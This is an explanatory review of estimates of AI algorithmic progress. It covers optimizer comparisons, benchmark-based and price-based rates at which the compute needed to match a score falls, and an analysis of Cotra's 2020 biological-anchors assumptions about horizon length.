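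It is still unclear whether the advantage can grow with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an optimizer whose advantage over AdamW grows with compute, reaching about 1.4-fold. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a growing advantage from a simplified mathematical model, but calls Wen and colleagues' finding of a shrinking advantage the most important challenge to that prediction. The paper suggests that the improvement in the scaling exponent may fade, possibly to zero, in larger models.

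Fewer training tokens don't always mean less training time, either. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests when both had the same data. AdamW won on language when the researchers measured training time instead, because Muon's calculations took up over half of that time. But the models were small and the researchers used a reference version of Muon. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a better implementation can keep the extra work under 10%. Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's when the researchers picked settings at random, so it may be a worse choice for someone with little time to tune.

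Adam, on which AdamW is based, dates from 2015, and Muon from 2024. If Muon's true advantage is 1.1- to 1.4-fold, nine years of optimizer research produced at most about half a halving of training compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that is less than four months of progress.

### Byrnes's accounting

If most individual inventions save so little compute, something else must explain the rapid progress measured in the regressions. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tries to work out how much each source contributed. He accepts that the Transformer made a huge difference and that the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice mattered in large runs. Apart from these, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018. A tenfold cut over that period would be an efficiency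 gain of about 30% a year, or a halving of the compute needed roughly every two and a half years.

This is an informed guess. Byrnes allows about threefold for mixture-of-experts, 1.5-fold for five other changes in Gundlach and colleagues' study, and another twofold for methods they didn't test, which multiply to ninefold. He puts other progress in four further groups:

- methods that make long contexts practical, which he considers important but can't quantify
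- engineering for particular hardware, which has a ceiling because a chip can't be more than 100% busy
- better training data
- changes he doesn't count as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length

As a check on his account, Byrnes tries to explain why matching GPT-2 with nanochat costs 600 times less than the original did. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8. He chose these numbers to see whether his account could fit, so the fact that they multiply to 600 isn't independent evidence for it. Under this split, learning algorithms and data together cut the compute needed 40-fold in seven years, a halving every 16 months, with data contributing more.

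Byrnes and Ho both rely on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) for the importance of data. Millidge cites how much AI companies spend on labelled data, and observes that Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3. Nobody tests for that kind of information, so some of the measured fall in training compute may come from leaving such material out of training.

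Byrnes is also skeptical of an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year in 2025. At that rate, they would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, the company might count a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only more compute. One reader replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that the rate may have been lower before.

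In another reply, a commenter listed the share of chip capacity that large training runs had used, which rose from 30% in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in several runs since 2022. By this measure, engineering had improved efficiency less than twofold, far below the 20-fold gain in Byrnes's first version, and he rewrote that part. The same commenter listed 15 methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and credited Muon alone with about a twofold gain. The optimizer comparisons suggest that figure is too high, but the untested methods are still a serious gap in the accounting. Gundlach answered that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that he considers several of the later methods important. For the years since mid-2023, Byrnes's total depends mostly on his own allowance of a twofold gain.

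The commenter also pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two 2023 model families on a reasoning test with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Because the older model was the more efficient one, the example shows how much developers differ at a given time but gives little evidence about progress.

Another objection is that Byrnes should count training a model to reason as efficiency, because it lets the model match a larger one that lacks such training. The reader who raised this added that the data for such training would be useless without the method, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Byrnes's tenfold limit therefore applies only to a narrow definition of the learning algorithm and can't be compared directly with Ho's estimate for all training.

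Byrnes attributes the eight-month halving time mostly to scale-dependent savings that look like steady invention. Another commenter doubted this, because the regression includes many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should show no progress. This objection is right in principle, but date and scale are correlated in the dataset.

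Better data doesn't easily explain the eight-month result either. Ho now gives data most of the credit. But his regression measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text, and Byrnes argues that better training data improves those predictions only slightly.

### If longer tasks need larger training runs

All the language-model experiments here trained models to predict the next token, so none tested whether delayed feedback changes the rate of progress. But if training on long tasks uses more compute, as Cotra's framework assumes, the measured halving time for those tasks could differ because of scale alone.

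If short-horizon training uses 10¹⁶ operations, long-horizon training uses 10²⁰, and the fitted lines apply to both, replacing an LSTM with a 2017-style Transformer would cut the compute needed 14-fold for short-horizon training and 280-fold for long-horizon training. Spread over the years from 2012 to 2023, these reductions give halving times of 35 and 16 months. Long-horizon training would seem to improve twice as fast, although both used the same invention. With a method whose advantage shrinks in larger runs, as Muon's did in Wen and colleagues' first study, long-horizon training would seem to improve more slowly. To test whether the horizon itself matters, researchers would have to compare short and long tasks at the same training compute and with the same starting algorithm.

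## Estimates from benchmark scores and prices

Experiments on small next-token predictors leave out much of what developers have worked on since 2023, such as synthetic data and training models to reason, but benchmark scores reflect all of it. The most direct way to use the scores is to fix one and track the least training compute of any model that has reached it. Two analyses of models released since 2023 give central estimates that this compute falls between sixfold and sixtyfold a year, halving every two to five months. That is much faster than the threefold yearly fall found in older studies of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Prices for a fixed score have also fallen quickly, but researchers attribute only about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms.

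### Matching a score with less compute

Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series illustrate the calculation. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, plus a tenth for post-training, it took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher on a range of tests and took about 7.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Training compute therefore fell 11-fold, which is about three and a half halvings, or one every 2.2 months.

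The newer model reasons at length before it answers. Aaron Scher, who made the comparison, reports that it wrote about 60 million tokens on one set of tests, while the older model wrote 8.5 million. He estimates that running those tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, an 11-fold increase that matches the 11-fold fall in training compute. Reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the fall in training compute, because the two models were also close in ability before post-training.

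Comparing only two models can give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and took about a fifth of the compute to train. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. xAI probably just used far more compute than it needed.

### A slope for each score level

Using more models makes the estimate less dependent on any one pair. For *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and tracks their prices, and its index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. For every fifth point on the index, Scher listed the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had. He then fitted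 a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

| Index score | Models that set the line | Months covered | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29 | 16-fold | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 70-fold | 2.0 |
| 15 | 6 | 28 | 11-fold | 3.5 |
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 8.6-fold | 3.9 |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 210-fold | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 17-fold | 3.0 |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26-fold | 2.6 |
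| 40 | 6 | 8 | 17-fold | 3.0 |
| 45 | 6 | 7 | 30,000-fold | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2.1-fold | 11 |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 11-fold | 3.4 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 5.7-fold | 4.8 |

Scher averaged the slopes with weights he chose by judgment, giving less weight to the two lowest levels and none to the top three. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which is a 57-fold reduction (he rounds it to 60) and a halving time of two months. The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, which is a 16-fold reduction and a halving time of about three months. An unweighted average of the twelve slopes gives a 30-fold reduction a year.

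The 45-point level accounts for much of the gap between these figures. Without it, the weighted mean falls to 1.39 orders of magnitude a year, or about 25-fold. The line for that level starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Scher concedes that no one found a way to cut compute tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the compute needed still falls about 3,000-fold a year, but the whole line covers only seven months, so small differences in release dates have a large effect on the yearly rate.

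The slopes in the table are not clearly steeper at harder levels. The steepest are at 45 and 25 points, and the shallowest is at 50. The higher levels have much shorter records because no model had reached them until recently. Each of the top three lines connects just two models released less than two months apart.

The 20-point level probably has the best evidence. Its trend line is based on eight models spanning 28 months, starting with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, just above the threshold. At this level, the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year, halving about every four months. The lines for 5, 10 and 15 points also start with GPT-4, because Scher had no compute estimates for weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 8.3. GPT-4 must have used more compute than a score of 5 required, so the lowest lines probably overstate how fast the compute needed fell.

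Errors in the compute estimates also tend to exaggerate the rate. The method always picks the model with the least compute, so it is likely to pick one whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis found rates such as 200-fold a year because the database had wrong entries for a few models, which he then corrected. When he used only the most reliable compute estimates, the median fell from 16-fold to 13-fold. When he included every estimate, it rose to 70-fold, and the slopes for the four highest levels implied that compute fell each year by a factor of between a hundred million and ten quadrillion or more.

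One reader argued that the method is unreliable because its results are so scattered. Scher replied that the scatter casts doubt on any particular number, but not on the conclusion that progress is faster than threefold a year. Only one of the twelve levels has a slower rate. After considering other studies, he estimates a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

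### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

A simple average of the ten tests disadvantages older models, because some of the tests involve using software tools over many steps, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023. Scher accepts that this "does rig the game against them", but thinks it reasonable to judge models by the work people now want from them.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind took another approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark:

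score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from the ImageNet regression. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. We can compare two models that never took the same test if both share tests with other models. Zero on this scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year.

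To separate algorithms from compute, the researchers assumed that

C = k · ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used the same training recipe at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among models that were the most capable at their release, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly fall in the compute needed was

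e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

They round this to sixfold, which gives a halving time of 4.6 months. Algorithms and data would therefore raise capability by about 0.3 a year, over half of the total improvement, even if developers stopped increasing training compute.

The weak point is k, which depends on only 12 models. The estimated reduction is fivefold a year using Llama and fourfold using Llama 2, but 20-fold using Llama 3.1. The Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, so the same improvement in capability counts as a much larger reduction in compute. The researchers could not explain the difference and distrusted the Llama 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to exclude it. Including statistical error, estimates across the three families range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year.

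Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones gives an estimate of ninefold. Estimating k from all models together gives about threefold, which is probably too low because newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute. A regression on date and compute together gives 20-fold. All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the researchers did not have enough data to test.

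As a check, they also looked for models that matched an earlier capability with less compute, much as Scher did. They used overlapping bands 0.3 units wide, ten of which had enough models to fit a line. The estimated fall in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The rate did not rise steadily with difficulty here either. It was 300- to 400-fold in two bands between 1.2 and 1.6, at or just below GPT-4's level, but only twofold in the two highest bands, which include the early reasoning model o1.

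The researchers consider this check less reliable than their main estimate because each line has few points. Scher thinks the direct method is better because the main estimate depends on three model families. Both objections seem reasonable. The two studies can't fully confirm each other because both use Epoch AI's compute figures for many of the same models.

Progress may also have accelerated, which would help to explain why these rates exceed those for 2012–2023. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the best models' scores rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterward, just short of the doubling the researchers required to count as an acceleration. The test is not very strict, since it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

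### Learning from a larger model

Distillation could explain much of the fast catch-up, because the compute recorded for a small model excludes the training of the larger model it learned from. The Rosetta Stone paper left known distilled models out of its main estimate, and including them changed the result only from sixfold to fivefold a year. However, companies seldom disclose distillation, so the supposedly undistilled group may still include a good deal of it. The paper suggests that even OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models of its time, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Many recent models also train on synthetic text, often written by other models.

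Scher argues against excluding distilled models from an estimate of catch-up, since developers will normally use whatever models exist to train new ones. But they can't always do so, because a company can keep its best model private or cut off a competitor's access, as Anthropic reportedly did when it stopped OpenAI employees from using Claude. Anson Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, considers distillation and synthetic data the strongest part of the case that better data drives progress. But he is not sure they can account for all of the progress, because studies that try to exclude them still find very fast rates of improvement.

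Companies with less compute seem to catch up quickly. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. These figures don't give a halving time, because a company's total spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, and the four-month lag doesn't show how much compute the followers used.

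### Training for the test

Benchmark scores can also rise without the model becoming as much more useful, either because developers train on material that resembles the test or because the questions and answers end up in the training text by accident. Either would exaggerate progress if it became more common over time. The reader who questioned Scher's method raised both possibilities, and Scher agreed that they were important limitations.

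The Rosetta Stone paper tested for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which leading companies had published their own results with ten on which they had not. If companies were training for the tests they advertise, their models should look more capable on the first group. They did, but only by 0.12 units, which is two or three months of progress. At the average value of k, that is worth about a doubling of training compute, so even if the whole difference came from training for the tests, it would account for only about one halving of the compute needed.

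The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a real effect. It also can't detect training that improves scores on both groups, such as practice on exam-style questions in general. Ho thinks the problem should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast rates, because models trained this way also do somewhat better on other work.

### More computation per answer

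Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort and ignored the extra computation each answer required. He defended this choice by saying that his main concern was whether dangerous abilities will spread. In one study he cited, language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. At that price, someone planning an attack cares mainly about whether a model can do the job. The reader replied that today's cheap tasks aren't the catastrophic ones, and that running costs still matter for tasks at the edge of what models can usefully do. Both arguments have merit because they concern different uses of the estimate.

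Reasoning may account for a large part of the measured rate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes it as an improvement comparable to the Transformer on at least some benchmarks, and Ho puts the early gain at roughly tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. If the 20-point line in Scher's data includes one tenfold gain from reasoning, the remaining improvement over its 28 months is 3.2-fold a year, about the same as the older estimates for pretraining. This calculation is rough because the gain from reasoning varies between tests and may be smaller for small models.

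Spending more on answers has also raised the scores of the best models. In Gundlach and colleagues' study of prices, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and programming. The researchers suggest that those subjects gained more from reinforcement learning, which improves a model without directly making it more expensive to run.

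### The falling price of a fixed score

Prices are a separate source of evidence, and they are public even when training compute is secret. Gundlach and colleagues collected archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's lowest price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

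To estimate how much algorithms contributed, the researchers looked only at open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Any company can sell access to open-weight models, so competition should keep prices near the cost of running them. The table gives yearly price reductions, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware |
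|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues adjust for hardware by assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by 30% a year. The title of the source they cite describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a slightly smaller improvement and would leave about 3.5-fold for algorithms. The choice of models affects the estimate more. With all open-weight models included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score hardly fell, and after the hardware adjustment it rose slightly. They suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. The threefold rate therefore describes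 improvement in the best value available to a buyer who cares about that test, which may not be typical of the field.

Other researchers have found much faster declines. Tadepalli reports that Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found price reductions of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These figures measure the price per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that their own data start later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Scher calculated a median of 37-fold a year from prices per token, but he defers to the studies that count tokens. He treats prices as weak evidence that his estimate for training compute is too high.

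The rate of decline still varies between tasks when researchers measure the cost of a whole answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Erol and colleagues, which found that the cost of getting a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

Prices fell faster at higher scores, whereas training compute showed no clear pattern. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, halving every 2.4 and 16 months respectively. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have lowered prices more at high scores. Timing could also contribute, because models had reached the lowest scores long before the price data began, while the highest scores were new and expensive. If prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, the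 31-fold rate won't last for any particular score.

The price of running a model can fall while the compute needed to train one stays the same or even rises. Because small models are cheaper to run, developers can train them on much more text than would be efficient for training alone. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the compute per answer about tenfold. Distillation, which Byrnes considers the main reason for the threefold yearly fall, also lowers running costs whenever a better large model becomes available to learn from.

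Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because each new record required a larger model or longer reasoning.

### Forecasts and compute limits in 2026

Scher's analysis included a testable prediction. In September 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, some model would score 65 after about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. The reader who had criticized his method made a similar prediction, a 13-fold reduction, although they disagreed about how much the data could show. The deadline has passed, but settling the forecast requires a reliable estimate of training compute for the qualifying model that used the least, and such estimates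 are the weakest part of the data.

Researchers who reviewed the evidence in 2026 reached different central estimates. Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is close to the median of the Rosetta Stone check and to the 20-point line in Scher's data, but he is skeptical of the direct method, partly because a few models determine each line. Gundlach's speedrun estimate in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* is much lower, at 1.6-fold, but it doesn't contradict Ho's because it leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

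Tadepalli uses a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His average gives half the weight to the price study and splits the rest between the older regressions and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' measured savings that doesn't grow with scale. He uses the rate in a model of whether automated research could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human staff. In that model, the efficiency of running AI systems has to grow faster than research staff did in recent years, which was about 2.4-fold a year. A rate of 2.5 barely meets this condition, 1.6 fails it, and 10 meets it easily. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result.

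The rate also affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold a year and writes that a government would have to keep lowering such a limit to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model beneath it, and that eventually a small, unmonitored cluster of chips would be enough to train one. The limit would have to fall tenfold about every 25 months at threefold a year, or about every seven months at 60-fold. Part of the faster rate, however, depends on distillation from ever better models. If the limit stopped developers from training those models, small developers could still learn from existing ones, but their progress would probably slow.

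## The 2020 forecast that gave long-horizon training a faster rate

Benchmark scores and prices give one rate for a whole model, whether its training feedback came at once or after days. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) instead assumes that the compute needed for long-horizon training halves every two years and the compute for short-horizon training every three. Cotra explains the difference by how much compute each kind of training needs to begin with, without mentioning late feedback. She wrote the report while working at the funder Open Philanthropy, to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI (roughly, AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast). The blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, gives her forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

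### How the horizon multiplies the compute

Cotra first estimates how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, then reduces the estimate year by year. The 2020 estimate comes from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person would have in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helps or hurts. P is the number of parameters, and training requires K × P^α stretches of experience, each of length H. The model has to run through a whole stretch to produce one useful piece of feedback, so each stretch takes F × H operations. If nothing else changes, training with a one-hour horizon takes 3,600 times as much compute as training with a one-second horizon.

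Cotra works through the example of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so she sets H at one hour. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with at least three billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per subjective second. Her estimates of how data needs grow with model size give K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The total is

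3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

The last two factors come to about 65 billion, so the model would need 65 billion hours of play, or more than seven million years. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the training would have cost about $200 million. She thought this explained why nobody had done it by 2020, since such a model wouldn't be very valuable. With a horizon of one second, the same formula gives a cost of about $65,000. (Her report prints 10¹¹ in place of the three billion parameters, which would give 4 × 10²⁶ operations, but the total she states follows from three billion.)

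For a transformative model, she set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. She was most uncertain about H and considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so she divided that range into three bands and made a separate estimate for each.

| Band | Effective horizon (median) | Operations needed in 2020 | Halving time | Room for improvement | Operations needed by 2100 |
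|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes (32 seconds) | 10³¹ | 3 years | about 2 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks (8.8 hours) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | about 3 orders | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years (1 year) | 10³⁸ | 2 years | about 4 orders | 10³⁴ |

(She prints the lower end of the long band as 8.8 hours, but its median and her statement that the bands are equally wide both imply 1.7 weeks.)

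Horizon length doesn't account for the whole difference in compute between the short and long bands. The long band's median horizon is a million times longer, but its compute is ten million times greater. Multiplying her central values for the other inputs by a one-year horizon gives 2 × 10³⁸ operations, close to her long-horizon figure. Using a 32-second horizon instead gives 2 × 10³², 20 times her short-horizon figure. Her short-horizon figure looks low for her own inputs, though part of the gap may arise because she combined whole probability distributions and rounded the results.

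### What the two rates change

If the compute needed halves every three years, it falls about 100-fold in 20 years, compared with about 1,000-fold if it halves every two years. Long-horizon training starts out needing ten million times as much compute as short-horizon training, so even with the faster rate it still needs about a million times as much by 2040.

Over longer periods, the limits on total improvement matter more than the rates. If the compute needed falls steadily until it reaches its limit, short-horizon training stops improving after 20 years and long-horizon training after about 27. The gap between their compute requirements is then five orders of magnitude, and it would be the same if both requirements had halved every two years.

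The endpoint of 3 × 10²⁹ doesn't fit her other figures. It is only 33 times lower than 10³¹, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, although she describes the room for improvement as about two. If the endpoint is right, short-horizon progress stops in about 2035 and the final gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude.

### Her reasons for the rates

Cotra sets out the rates in the fourth part of the report. She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months for ImageNet and Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months for the fields in Grace's study. She then used her judgment to choose longer halving times of two and three years, which are 1.5 and 2.25 times the ImageNet figure.

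She had two reasons for expecting slower progress than researchers had measured. First, both studies covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of people could work on directly. Nobody can work directly on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. Researchers can only reduce the compute needed for things like image classifiers and language models, and those gains may not carry over. Second, a transformative model might depend on several partly separate abilities, such as vision, language and motor control. If three abilities each took a third of the compute, a method that halved the compute for one would reduce the total by only a sixth.

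Both reasons apply at least as strongly to long-horizon training. A researcher can find out within minutes whether a change helps a small model predict text, but may wait much longer to learn whether it helps a model run a year-long project. On these grounds alone, the compute needed for long-horizon training should fall more slowly.

Cotra gave long-horizon training the faster rate for another reason. She argues that if training a transformative model already takes little compute, further savings should be hard to find and there is less room for them. Rose Hadshar quotes this passage in a comparison of Cotra's inputs with other people's forecasts. The argument links the rate to how much compute training needs in 2020. Nothing in the passage is about the length of the horizon or the delay before feedback.

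Her other estimates follow the same pattern. Besides the three bands, she considered three cases based on other biological comparisons:

- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. It needs about 10²⁸ operations and halves every 3.5 years.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. It needs about 3 × 10³³ operations and halves every three years.
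- The evolution anchor starts from the computation in all animal brains since neurons first evolved. It needs about 10⁴¹ operations and halves every two years.

The genome anchor is the most informative of these because its effective horizon is between one and 32 years, yet it has the short band's slower rate. If she had based the rates on horizon length, it should have had the long band's two-year halving time. Its starting compute is a little below the medium band's. Across all six cases, the halving time shortens or stays the same as the starting compute rises.

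The argument about room for improvement has some merit. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, so a training method that needs 10³⁸ is probably very wasteful. But the 10³¹ for short-horizon training is also ten million times the human figure, so a limit of two orders of magnitude on its improvement looks low. Cotra thinks part of the human advantage comes from evolution, which a training run may have to repeat. Room for improvement also limits how far progress can go without determining how fast it goes. If each experiment on long-horizon training takes a year, researchers could have plenty left to discover and still discover it slowly.

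Of the four main inputs to her model, Cotra wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She saw "massive room for judgment" in how much to lengthen the halving times and expected some readers to prefer shorter ones. When she released the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she also warned that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs well.

### Ways to shorten a horizon

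Cotra's main argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The usual training methods are far less efficient. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, needed 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

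She doubted that researchers could design a learning method as efficient as a human's. Instead, they might use ordinary training to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution probably found the human way of learning by selecting among animals over whole generations. By analogy, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

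In such training, a population of models might compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time. Or a model might spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result.

She also expected researchers to find ways around the problem, such as having people judge actions before the consequences arrive. Parents praise children for brushing their teeth, so the children learn a habit whose benefits take decades to appear. A model can likewise imitate experts or learn from people's ratings of each step. This would save the most compute if recognizing good behavior takes a much smaller network than producing it. Researchers could then use a few human ratings to train a small model to score actions, and that model could provide feedback as often as needed.

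Another way is to build long decisions out of short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain it as a chain of simple judgments about the offer, the company's value and its prospects. Researchers could train a model on the individual judgments, let it combine many of them into a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games similarly, by searching through many moves and then training its network to imitate the results of the search.

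Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. In Cotra's example, a large enough model that practices adding numbers with more and more digits will probably learn the general rules of addition, because they are the most natural way to get all the sums right. It could then add numbers longer than any it had practiced on.

Even when a task does require some long-range behavior, the behavior may be simple. Cotra imagines a robot with many joints that earns a reward if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Walking is hard to learn but gives feedback at every step. "Keep going left" takes 10,000 steps to test, but it is such a simple rule that a few examples may be enough. With N short examples and M long ones, the effective horizon is roughly

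(N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M)

If there is one long example for every 10,000 short ones, this comes to about two steps. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to beat strong players with a horizon of only about two minutes. It fought so well at close quarters that it could win with mediocre long-term strategy.

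Finally, some work has a shorter natural horizon. A venture capitalist's job, for example, is partly a series of separate decisions about companies, each taking hours or days. Other tasks may need the model to act only at the start, after which a simulation can run without it. Cotra expected running the simulation to take much less compute than running the model.

How much these methods help depends on the mix of short-horizon and long-horizon skills that a task requires, and she was very uncertain about it. If 1% of the training had to have a one-year horizon, the effective horizon would be at least three and a half days, however short the rest was. In another of her models, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills with the next-shortest horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years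 if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Training compute differs about 150,000-fold between these two cases, much more than the 10,000-fold improvement she allows for long-horizon training by 2100. She found that different intuitions about this mix explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

These methods provide a better argument for a faster long-horizon rate than the one Cotra gave. The compute needed for long-horizon training can fall for the same reasons it falls for short-horizon training, and also because researchers find ways to get feedback sooner. Shortening the effective horizon from a year to an hour would reduce the compute almost 9,000-fold, close to the four orders of magnitude in her table. Cotra thought horizons of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate model would make short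 horizons more likely over time, though her own model keeps their probability fixed.

### How the forecast has held up

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Most later critics thought even 2040 was too late, and several blamed the assumptions about algorithms.

In his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used figures that John Crox had collected the year before to grade Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson were close on growth in spending and on the falling price of computing. But they had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.3-fold a year, and Epoch AI's estimate was threefold. The first rate halves the compute needed every 32 months and the second every 7.6 months. Over five years, they compound to a 4-fold and a 243-fold saving. Including spending and hardware, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to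 grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. By these figures, about three quarters of the shortfall came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

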